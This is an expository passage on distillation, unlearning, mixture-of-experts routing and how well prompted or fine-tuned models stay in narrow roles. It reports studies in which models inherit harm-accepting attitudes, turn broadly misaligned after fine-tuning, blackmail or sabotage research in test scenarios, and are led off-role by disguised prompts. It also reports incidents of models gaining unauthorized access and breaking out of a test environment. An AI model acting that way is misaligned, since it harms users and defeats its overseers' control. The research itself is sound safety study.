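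A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has weights *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is the small change that makes it love owls. Let *J* describe how the outputs for number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about *Jδ*. If training lowers the squared difference, the student's first step is

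Δ*θ* = *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*

where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this step and *δ* is *η*|*Jδ*|², which can't be negative. So even though the prompts have nothing to do with owls, the step never takes the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually takes it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides *δ*, so there is no such guarantee.

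Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing the teacher model to love an animal works much like adding one fixed vector to its internal activity. The vector also slightly shifts which numbers the model chooses, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to reproduce this shift learns the vector, and with it the love of the animal. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector while the teacher was writing numbers, the student acquired almost none of this preference. Vectors from OLMo, a different model, made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

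Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended heavily on the prompt and on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to frozen weights. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it when they trained all the weights of a small model with 160 million parameters.

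Tang and colleagues also showed that a preference can transfer even when teacher and student don't share a model. They counted how many students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group. With a shared model, 97% did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models shared only the random weights from before pretraining, 47% did, with a median increase of 6 points. When the models shared neither those weights nor the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after so much training on numbers that the students got worse at ordinary language.

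*Imprinting*, by Tang and Yen (2026), is more relevant to the shop because random numbers are unusual training data. Tang and Yen made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. They had both versions answer the same science and mathematics questions, then trained student models only on the correct answers.

They then gave the students scenarios in which an AI manager must choose between its goal and someone's safety. Students built on an older Qwen model avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. For students built on IBM's Granite, the figures were 52% and 28%.

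Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. When the researchers left these tokens out of training, the gap shrank by 29% for the Qwen students and 59% for the Granite students. The gap remained when another model rewrote the answers. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers made students more cautious, but those with the harm-accepting teacher were still less cautious than those with an unmodified one. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data instead made all of them much less cautious.

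The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and it didn't consistently change whether students refused harmful requests. Tang and Yen also deliberately gave their teachers opposite attitudes, so choosing between two commercial models could have a much smaller effect. Repeated distillation doesn't seem to amplify such traits. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), seven traits mostly faded or held steady from one generation to the next.

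The shop could still have a problem that it can't find by reading its training data. Even if every answer is correct and polite, the student model could inherit an attitude that appears only in a situation the answers never covered.

### Removing a skill by starting again

Starting weights also matter when a developer wants to leave an ability out of a model. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model to stop showing an ability, such as knowing how to make weapons, but a little fine-tuning usually brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that the ability can return this way even when the unlearning looks perfect.

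Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean again, it relearned the language quickly. A randomly initialized network trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's weights had kept most of what was needed for Korean, even though it no longer affected the outputs.

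There usually isn't an English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also applied ordinary unlearning methods and distilled the results into networks with random weights. The distilled networks relearned the removed skill much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning.

They also tried a cheaper version, which damages the old weights instead of discarding them:

*θ*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>old</sub> + *αβN*

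Here *N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength, and *α* runs from 0, which keeps the old weights, to 1, which replaces them with noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher *α* makes the removal more durable but takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the removal was about as durable as that achieved by retraining from scratch on filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% of the computation.

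Most of this evidence comes from very small models and simple skills. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method made weapons-related knowledge harder to relearn but also lowered general test scores by about 5%. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off in that test.

A teacher's outputs can pass on a love of owls but not knowledge of Korean. One reason is that an attitude may need only a small, consistent shift in a student that already knows what owls are. A language takes an enormous amount of information, and a fresh network can't learn it from outputs that no longer contain it. But the *Imprinting* results show that using a different base model doesn't reliably filter out attitudes, so starting with a fresh network might not either.

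The distilled specialists that companies use are seldom trained from scratch. Hsieh and colleagues began with pretrained T5 models, DeepSeek began with Qwen and Llama, and NVIDIA's procedure begins with an existing small model. Even in 2015, Hinton and colleagues started their specialist image classifiers with the weights of a generalist model. A support model made this way can inherit from two general models, the one that supplied its starting weights and the one that supplied its training answers.

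Specialized systems have therefore returned, but mostly as products of general ones. In 2019 Drexler hoped that a narrow curriculum would limit a specialized system's knowledge. Distillation can provide that curriculum, but the student model has usually already been trained on a broad one. To avoid this, the shop would have to train its model from random weights and pay again for the language ability that a pretrained model already has. If that raised the cost of distillation from $50,000 to $5 million, the shop would need about 556 million calls to the small model to recover the cost.

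## Mixture-of-experts and modularity inside one model

Many large models contain small networks called "experts", a name that suggests something like Drexler's services inside a single system. His 2019 report cites an early design of this kind, known as mixture-of-experts, to show that a division of labor can emerge during training. If experts did divide knowledge by subject, a foundation model would be closer to the report's picture of AI than it looks from outside.

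### How a router chooses experts

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. An ordinary layer includes a feed-forward network, which applies all its weights to every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks side by side, plus a small router. The router gives each expert a score, based on the list of numbers that represents the token at that point. It keeps the *k* highest scores, turns them into weights that sum to 1, and adds the chosen experts' outputs in those proportions:

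*y* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *g*<sub>*i*</sub>*E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), with *g*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *x* is the token's list of numbers, *E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is its score. Both sums include only the *k* chosen experts.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. The router keeps the first two. Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e* is about 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 and 2.72/10.11, or about 0.73 and 0.27. The other two experts don't run. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts.

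*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) describes a model that uses this rule, with eight experts in each of 32 layers and two active per token in each layer. Each expert is a piece of one layer, so it can't answer a question by itself. Eight experts make 28 possible pairs, so a token can take 28<sup>32</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>46</sup>, routes through the model.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a variant that squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 before comparing them. With the scores above, the weights would be about 0.55 and 0.45. DeepSeek-V3 also has shared experts that process every token. Its router scores the other experts by how closely the token's vector matches one stored for each expert. Drexler proposed this kind of nearest-match search for sending requests to services, and he listed mixture-of-experts among his examples. But he had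 in mind requests such as finding the objects in a street scene, while this router handles a word or part of one.

### Total and active parameters

Most experts aren't used for any given token, so the model has far more parameters than it uses at once. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. If its shared parts have *a* billion parameters and each of the eight sets of experts has *b* billion, then *a* + 8*b* = 47 and *a* + 2*b* = 13, so *b* is about 5.7 and *a* is about 1.7. So the "8x7B" in Mixtral's full name doesn't mean eight separate models of 7 billion parameters.

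DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only its active parameters to compute each token. This weakens one argument for separate specialists, that a huge general model wastes computation on simple requests. But the model still needs memory for all its parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. The design doesn't help a shop that wants to run the model on a small machine, because the shop can't tell in advance which experts its customers' messages will need.

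### Why developers balance the experts

Without correction, a router tends to favor a few experts, which get more training, improve, and then attract even more tokens. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found that the busiest expert in one model received almost 18 times the average load. With a correction, this fell to 1.14 times, and the model's perplexity improved from 39.8 to 35.6. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open model with 64 experts per layer, reports that without balancing, the first layer initially sent every token to one expert. It later began to use a second, while the rest took up memory but went unused.

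The usual correction is a penalty during training:

*L* = *N* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*P*<sub>*i*</sub>

*N* is the number of experts, *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and one choice per token, even use gives 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. Sending every token to the same expert with probability 1 gives 4.

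DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses another method. When choosing experts, it adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. It lowers that number if the expert is overloaded and raises it if the expert is underused. If the second expert in the example above were overloaded, it could lose its place to the third. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very weak penalty, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

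Balancing can work against specialization by subject. If a batch of training text is all about chemistry, the penalty pushes the router to spread chemistry across every expert. OLMoE's developers suspected that this was one reason earlier researchers had found so little specialization. The effect should be weaker when balancing is applied over a large, varied batch, since some experts can then take most of the chemistry while others handle other subjects.

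### The evidence behind the 2019 claim

In section 38.6 of his report, Drexler described the 2017 system as a manager that delegates sentence fragments to experts, which "spontaneously specialize" during training. He expected the incentives for specialization to grow as tasks became broader and less connected. In section 21.6, he suggested that hierarchies of experts could eventually learn history, molecular biology and mathematics.

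The evidence for specialization in the 2017 paper is thin, consisting mainly of sample phrases for three of the 2,048 experts in part of an English-to-French translator. One expert responded to words about research and innovation, another to "a" in phrases like "plays a critical", and the third to words about speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly". These experts divide the labor, but nothing like the way a chemist and an accountant would. Drexler himself called the specialties "peculiar".

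A distinction in his report also counts against the example. According to the heading of section 15.5, structure comes from "composing components, not partitioning unitary systems". Shazeer and colleagues trained the experts and the router together as one network, so their model is a partitioned unitary system.

Another of their results favors general models. Google's shared network for twelve language pairs, which Drexler also cited, had done slightly worse than separate networks. The mixture-of-experts version beat the separate networks on eight of the twelve pairs, with about half the computation per step. It had 8.7 billion parameters, compared with about 3.3 billion for the twelve separate networks combined, and using experts gave it this extra capacity without a matching increase in computation. Dividing the work among experts inside one network thus removed a reason to use separate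 networks.

### Subjects, syntax or neither

Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialized by subject and didn't find any. In the three layers they examined, the router distributed physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers in almost the same way. Only a set of artificially generated mathematics problems was distributed slightly differently. The router did respond to form, often sending the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and it treated indentation similarly. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports a similar pattern in another model, whose experts specialized little by subject or programming language, more by human language, and most by individual token, regardless of context.

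In OLMoE, by contrast, many experts received far more scientific papers or computer code than chance would predict. Its developers suggested that Mixtral's experts might be less distinct because they had all started as copies of one network from an existing model, while OLMoE's had trained from scratch. Models also differ in how much their experts specialize by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found a measurable preference for either Hebrew or English in 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model, but in only about a quarter of those in a Nemotron model.

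In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether experts specialize by subject. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) tested ten models with up to 120 billion parameters. They concluded that subject experts exist and that steering tokens toward them improves results without more training. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found much narrower roles, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. An expert with that role works mostly on scientific papers but doesn't specialize in science.

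Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested in *RouterInterp* whether each expert has one subject. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable features, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. If an expert handled only one subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3 groups for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so the experts had some coherence but covered many unrelated things.

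They suggest that mixing unrelated topics in one expert has an advantage. Organic chemistry and French verbs seldom come up at the same token, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Two closely related topics would interfere with each other more often.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They studied neurons, the individual units inside experts, in six models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each kind of text, such as medicine or code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Two random selections of neurons would share about 6%.

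The models therefore organize knowledge partly by subject, but the divisions between subjects don't match the divisions between experts. On average, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were important for only one kind of text, and the router favored those experts for that text. The same experts also held neurons for other subjects, so if an expert has several times its share of the chemistry neurons, one researcher may reasonably call it a chemistry expert and another may call it mixed.

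Subject isn't the only dividing line either. Neurons important for multiple-choice questions and for ordinary text with similar content overlapped by only about 35%.

Zhou and colleagues also used their measurements to shrink models. Keeping the most useful three-quarters of the neurons, chosen across all the experts, preserved 91% to 98% of the models' performance on average. On one model, this method scored 2.9 points higher than a method that removes whole experts. That is only one comparison, but it suggests that experts aren't the natural units to remove.

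Drexler was right that networks develop specialized parts without anyone planning it. But those parts are too small and too mixed in function to be evidence that broad systems naturally split into services.

### Experts trained apart and then merged

Developers can get experts that specialize more clearly by subject if they train them separately. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta took Llama 2, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. Each copy got better at its own subject but lost some of its ability in others. The researchers then combined the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original as experts in one model. They averaged the remaining weights and trained the whole model a little more to route tokens among the experts.

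The merged model beat the original in all three areas and came close to the mathematics copy at mathematics. Separate training is also convenient, because the copies don't have to exchange updates. This is the "loosely-coupled" learning Drexler recommended. But averaging and joint training blend the specialists, so a developer can't later extract the mathematics expert as a working model.

*Self-MoE* (2024) describes a model with experts built for areas such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. Its router sends coding tasks mostly to the coding expert, though it also often uses the reasoning expert for other tasks. Routers can therefore assign tasks by subject, at least partly, if developers build the experts that way.

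*FlexOlmo* (2025), by Weijia Shi, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues, lets organizations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organization receives a public model and trains a new expert next to a frozen copy of the public one. The attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, also stay frozen. Because all the new experts learn to work with the same frozen components, they can later run together without having been trained together. Each organization also supplies the vector that the router uses to find its expert.

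The largest version had 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. Across 31 tasks, adding the separately trained experts raised performance by an average of 41% relative to the public model alone. An organization can withdraw by having its expert deleted. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at a news task but changed its performance little on unrelated tasks.

FlexOlmo comes closest of these designs to composing a model from components. Its contributors still all depend on the same public model, because an expert can't run without that model's attention layers.

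### Capabilities that a developer can delete

Other researchers train one model but control where it stores a particular ability. Alex Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced this approach in *Gradient Routing* (2024). During training, a gradient shows how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes for chosen examples, so the model stores what it learns from those examples mainly in a selected set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights.

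In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories and confined what it learned from stories about forests and trees to an assigned set of weights. Deleting those weights made the model worse at such stories, and the ability was harder to restore with further training than after ordinary unlearning. The method also worked when the researchers had labeled only some of the relevant stories. Once training on labeled stories has shaped the assigned weights, they also respond to unlabeled forest stories, and much of the learning from those stories takes place in them.

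*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) simplifies the method. Let *θ*<sub>keep</sub> be the weights that stay and *θ*<sub>remove</sub> the weights to delete. When the model trains on text labeled as dangerous, the software computes all the gradients but updates only *θ*<sub>remove</sub>. When it trains on text labeled as safe, the software sets *θ*<sub>remove</sub> to zero, so the weights in *θ*<sub>keep</sub> are trained to work without it. The earlier method interrupted the gradients partway through the network, which also disturbed the training of other weights.

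In a test on English Wikipedia, the researchers used the new method to remove biology from a small model. When some labels were wrong, the method gave a better balance between losing biology and keeping other knowledge than leaving biology out of the training data. The model also took seven times as many steps to relearn biology as one treated with a standard unlearning method. The new method removes most of the relevant weights, whereas ordinary unlearning often leaves an ability in the weights, as with the Korean that a bilingual model quickly relearned.

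A developer could keep the full model for approved biologists and give everyone else the reduced one, while paying for only one training run. But the test involved a small model and a subject with fairly clear boundaries. Dangerous chemistry shares most of its content with ordinary chemistry, and a very capable model might reconstruct some of the removed material from the knowledge that remains.

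*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to a mixture-of-experts model that already contains hazardous knowledge. Training on hazardous text updates only a set of target experts and the routers. For general text, the software sets the target experts' scores to minus infinity, so the router can't choose them and the original experts learn to process that text without them. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts should decay because this training never reinforces it.

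This would spare the developer from training a new model. But the attention layers and any shared experts stay frozen, so whatever hazardous knowledge they hold will remain. Decay is also less reliable than deletion. The right test is to remove the target experts and measure how quickly someone can restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

### Routing between whole models

The router that ChatGPT used at GPT-5's launch instead sent each request to one of two complete models, a fast one or a slower one. According to OpenAI, the router considered the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". It learned from signals such as users switching models themselves.

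Each model could answer on its own, so OpenAI could test the two separately, and developers could call either one directly. The router needed testing too. It broke down for part of launch day, and chief executive Sam Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had stopped routing automatically for users of its free and cheapest paid plans, who would get the fast model by default.

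Separate services have interfaces of their own, and people can test them individually. Different organizations can own them, and removing one needn't damage the rest. The designs in this section provide these advantages to different degrees:

| Design | Own interface | Own test | Own owner | Removal without damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture-of-experts | No | Not as a working service | No | Some experts can go, but no subject goes cleanly |
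| Branch-Train-MiX | Before merging | Before merging | Before merging | No |
| FlexOlmo | Only with the public model | Yes, with the public model | Yes | Mostly |
| Gradient routing and its successors | No | By running the model with and without the weights | No | Mostly, in small models |
| GPT-5 at launch | Yes | Yes | Possible, but OpenAI owned both | Yes |

GPT-5's launch design comes closest to separate services, but it divided work mainly by difficulty, and its two models may have come from the same base model. FlexOlmo and gradient routing do more to separate knowledge, but the largest developers have little commercial reason to use them. A company that already controls all its training data doesn't need FlexOlmo to combine it, and most customers don't pay extra for a model that knows less. Demand is more likely to come from data owners who want the right to withdraw their data, or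 from regulators who want proof that a dangerous ability is gone.

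## Whether a prompted or fine-tuned model is a bounded service

A company that wants a narrow service usually takes a general model and tells it to do one job. The resulting service may have the limits that the 2019 services report assumed, but those limits come from different sources, and some are much easier to break.

### Ability, disposition and access

An AI system may stay within its task because it can't do anything else (a bound on ability), because it can do other things but reliably declines to (disposition), or because it lacks the means, such as a password or a connection to the payment system (access). Similarly, a bank clerk may never steal from customers because she doesn't know how, because she is honest, or because the bank's software blocks it.

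The translation networks that Drexler described in 2019 had all three bounds. If someone asked one to forget the translation and write a poem, it would try to translate that request into French. It couldn't write the poem, its training had given it no tendency to obey requests, and it was connected only to a text box. In a section of his report titled "Strong optimization is a strong constraint", Drexler reasoned that if a system's objective is limited and penalizes wasted resources and off-task effects, harder optimization should make unintended behavior rarer.

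In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) created 21 narrow assistants by giving general models written instructions. One of them, BankHelper, explains how to check a balance, activate a card or freeze a lost one. It must send customers elsewhere for transfers and loans, never ask for a PIN, and answer anything off topic with a fixed apology. But the underlying model can still write a poem, because its developer optimized the weights for a huge range of tasks and the bank's instructions don't change them.

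The instructions also tell the model that it "cannot execute transactions". If the bank hasn't connected the model to a payment system, it couldn't execute them even without this sentence. If the bank has connected it, the sentence is just another instruction that the model may or may not follow.

| Bound | Translation network of 2019 | General model with a bank's instructions | General model fine-tuned for the bank |
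|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can only translate | Nearly everything the model could do before | Much the same, with some skills stronger or weaker |
| Disposition | Learned no other behavior | Depends on following the instructions | Depends on training and instructions |
| Access | Text in, text out | Whatever the bank connects | Whatever the bank connects |

### How well models keep to a narrow role

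To test disposition, Lei and colleagues gave each assistant questions it should answer, along with 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects such as astronomy and world religions. They also had a language model rewrite the unrelated questions to look like part of the assistant's normal work. These are some of the results in English, in percent:

| Model | Answered on-topic questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
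|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

Most of these models could recognize that a plain question about astronomy was outside a bank assistant's scope. The open-weight models failed much more often when the question was disguised. Mistral did best among them, partly because it refused a lot, including more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most of the plain out-of-scope questions but refused most of the disguised ones, perhaps because the disguises looked like manipulation and the plain questions looked harmless.

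Refusal rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 30% of plain off-topic questions when given only the first of eight parts of its instructions, and 82% when given all eight. Adding a reminder of the instructions after the user's message raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. But the same reminder made Gemma-3 refuse most of the questions it was supposed to answer.

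One failure also made others more likely. Llama, acting as a human-resources assistant, at first refused 69% of disguised questions, but once it had answered one, it refused only 3% of later ones in the same conversation.

Fine-tuning didn't reliably help either. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 examples of when to answer and when to refuse. After training, Gemma-3 refused 54% of plain off-topic questions, down from 94%, although it got better at refusing disguised ones. A small Qwen model refused 3% of the plain questions, down from 60%. The same models had written the examples of good answers without an assigned role, so the training may have taught them to behave like ordinary chatbots. A developer with more data and better examples could probably do much better.

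Lei and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that a model has escaped its operator's control if it answers an off-topic question about astronomy. Such an answer harms nobody, and a model that is lax about trivia might still be strict about PINs. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already did well. Still, Lei and colleagues got both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a coding question outside their roles by disguising it further.

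A bound on disposition is probabilistic, so repeated attempts can get past it, whereas asking the old translation network for a poem 20 times would not produce one. Claude Opus 4.1 answered about 5% of the disguised questions. If each of a user's attempts had that chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 62%.

### Narrow training with broad effects

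In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far beyond the training examples, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". So although fine-tuning changes the weights, it may not confine a model more firmly than a prompt does.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data labeled the code as insecure. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Variety in the data mattered, since models trained on only 500 different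 examples showed little misalignment (The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*).

The fine-tuned model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so a company that tested only whether its model refused dangerous requests could have missed the change.

Other researchers soon produced stronger effects with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Their models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time and were more coherent.

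The OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. A model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens the kind of character who would give them. The researchers separated GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. They found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Fine-tuning also caused misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so damage to that training can't be the whole explanation.

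The characters seem to come from ordinary human writing. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced persona features in open models to web texts about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

It may also be easier for a model to learn to be harmful in general than to be harmful only about money. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They also trained a model on risky financial advice using different learning schedules, looking for one that taught the advice equally well without making the model more broadly harmful, but found none.

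The size of the effect varies enormously, though. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior outside the subject of the training data. If *r* is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate after, their score is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

A model that misbehaved on 10% of prompts before and 55% after would score 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen's score may be so low because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

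After training on the insecure-code data that started this research, the eight models averaged 0.00 on eight of Betley's original questions. The training did increase discriminatory answers, so testing with those questions alone would have missed a real change.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. That is a reason for caution about other reports of quick repairs, including Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

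A bank that fine-tunes on well-handled conversations probably faces little risk of emergent misalignment. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the models barely got worse. But many companies would train on old transcripts that nobody has carefully checked. Zhang and colleagues found that training on even the most upvoted human answers in a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones.

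### Good behavior that carries over

Developers want good behavior learned in training to generalize as readily as bad behavior sometimes does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested older Claude models in fictional scenarios where an agent could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. In one comparison, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which it turned down similar unethical options reduced this only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed it reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

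Training on a dataset in which the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice matched the best result from the test-like data with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although neither these texts nor the advice dataset closely resembled the tests.

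Training on situations close to a test may not carry over so well to unfamiliar ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

A company that fine-tunes a model therefore can't safely assume either that the effects will stay within its examples or that they will spread beyond them. The effects also depend on how the developer trained the model earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

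Even an assistant's name may affect its behavior. In one of their tests, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. They suspect that another name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it. The result comes from one older model in one kind of test, but it may be relevant to deployed products because companies routinely give their assistants names like BankHelper.

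### Taking an ability away

An operator needn't worry about whether a model will use an ability it doesn't have. Unlearning seldom removes an ability for long. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) notes that people could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistant safeguards with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Distilling the model into a fresh network after unlearning, or confining an ability to removable weights from the start, gives more durable results, though mostly in small models so far.

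O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep a model from learning the material at all. They searched the pretraining text for a list of terms from areas of biology related to weapons. The search flagged documents containing at least two of the terms, and a small classifier could then check whether each one was actually a problem. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection, including plenty of harmless biology.

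The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject and did about as well as an unfiltered one on everything else tested. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. For comparison, the researchers tested "circuit breaking", which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it didn't teach the filtered models what they had never learned.

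This is the best evidence that developers can bound what a general model can do. But the attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and a determined group could train for much longer. The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer. A model's ability therefore depends partly on the information it can access, because a filtered model with a search engine can look up much of what it never learned.

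Filtering also helps the bank less than it helps society. Removing one subject from a general model is useful if the subject is weapons, but it doesn't produce a model that knows only banking. Customers mention holidays, divorces and broken phones when they describe their problems, so a model that had never read about these would be a poor assistant.

### Permissions and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

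Access is the bound a bank can control most directly. Suppose it wants BankHelper to tell customers their balances. The bank's server could take the account number from the customer's login and give the model no way to enter another. A customer then couldn't use the model to see a stranger's balance, whatever the model outputs. If the bank instead gave the model a function that looks up any account number, and instructed it to look up only the customer's own, a customer who got the model to ignore that instruction could see a stranger's balance. For transfers, the server could set a maximum and require the customer to approve each one in the bank's app.

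These limits don't depend on the model's character or on what it learned in pretraining. But even a model with no tools can affect the world through the people who read its answers. For example, a bank assistant with no ability to move money can still persuade a customer to make a transfer. Lei and colleagues mention that Air Canada had to honor an offer its chatbot made to a customer.

Access limits also fail if the software that enforces them has flaws, and advanced models are good at finding flaws. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and OpenAI's model that broke out of its test environment is a similar case. A much weaker barrier would have been enough to contain the old translation network.

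Developers can also limit users' access to a model's abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model to answer instead.

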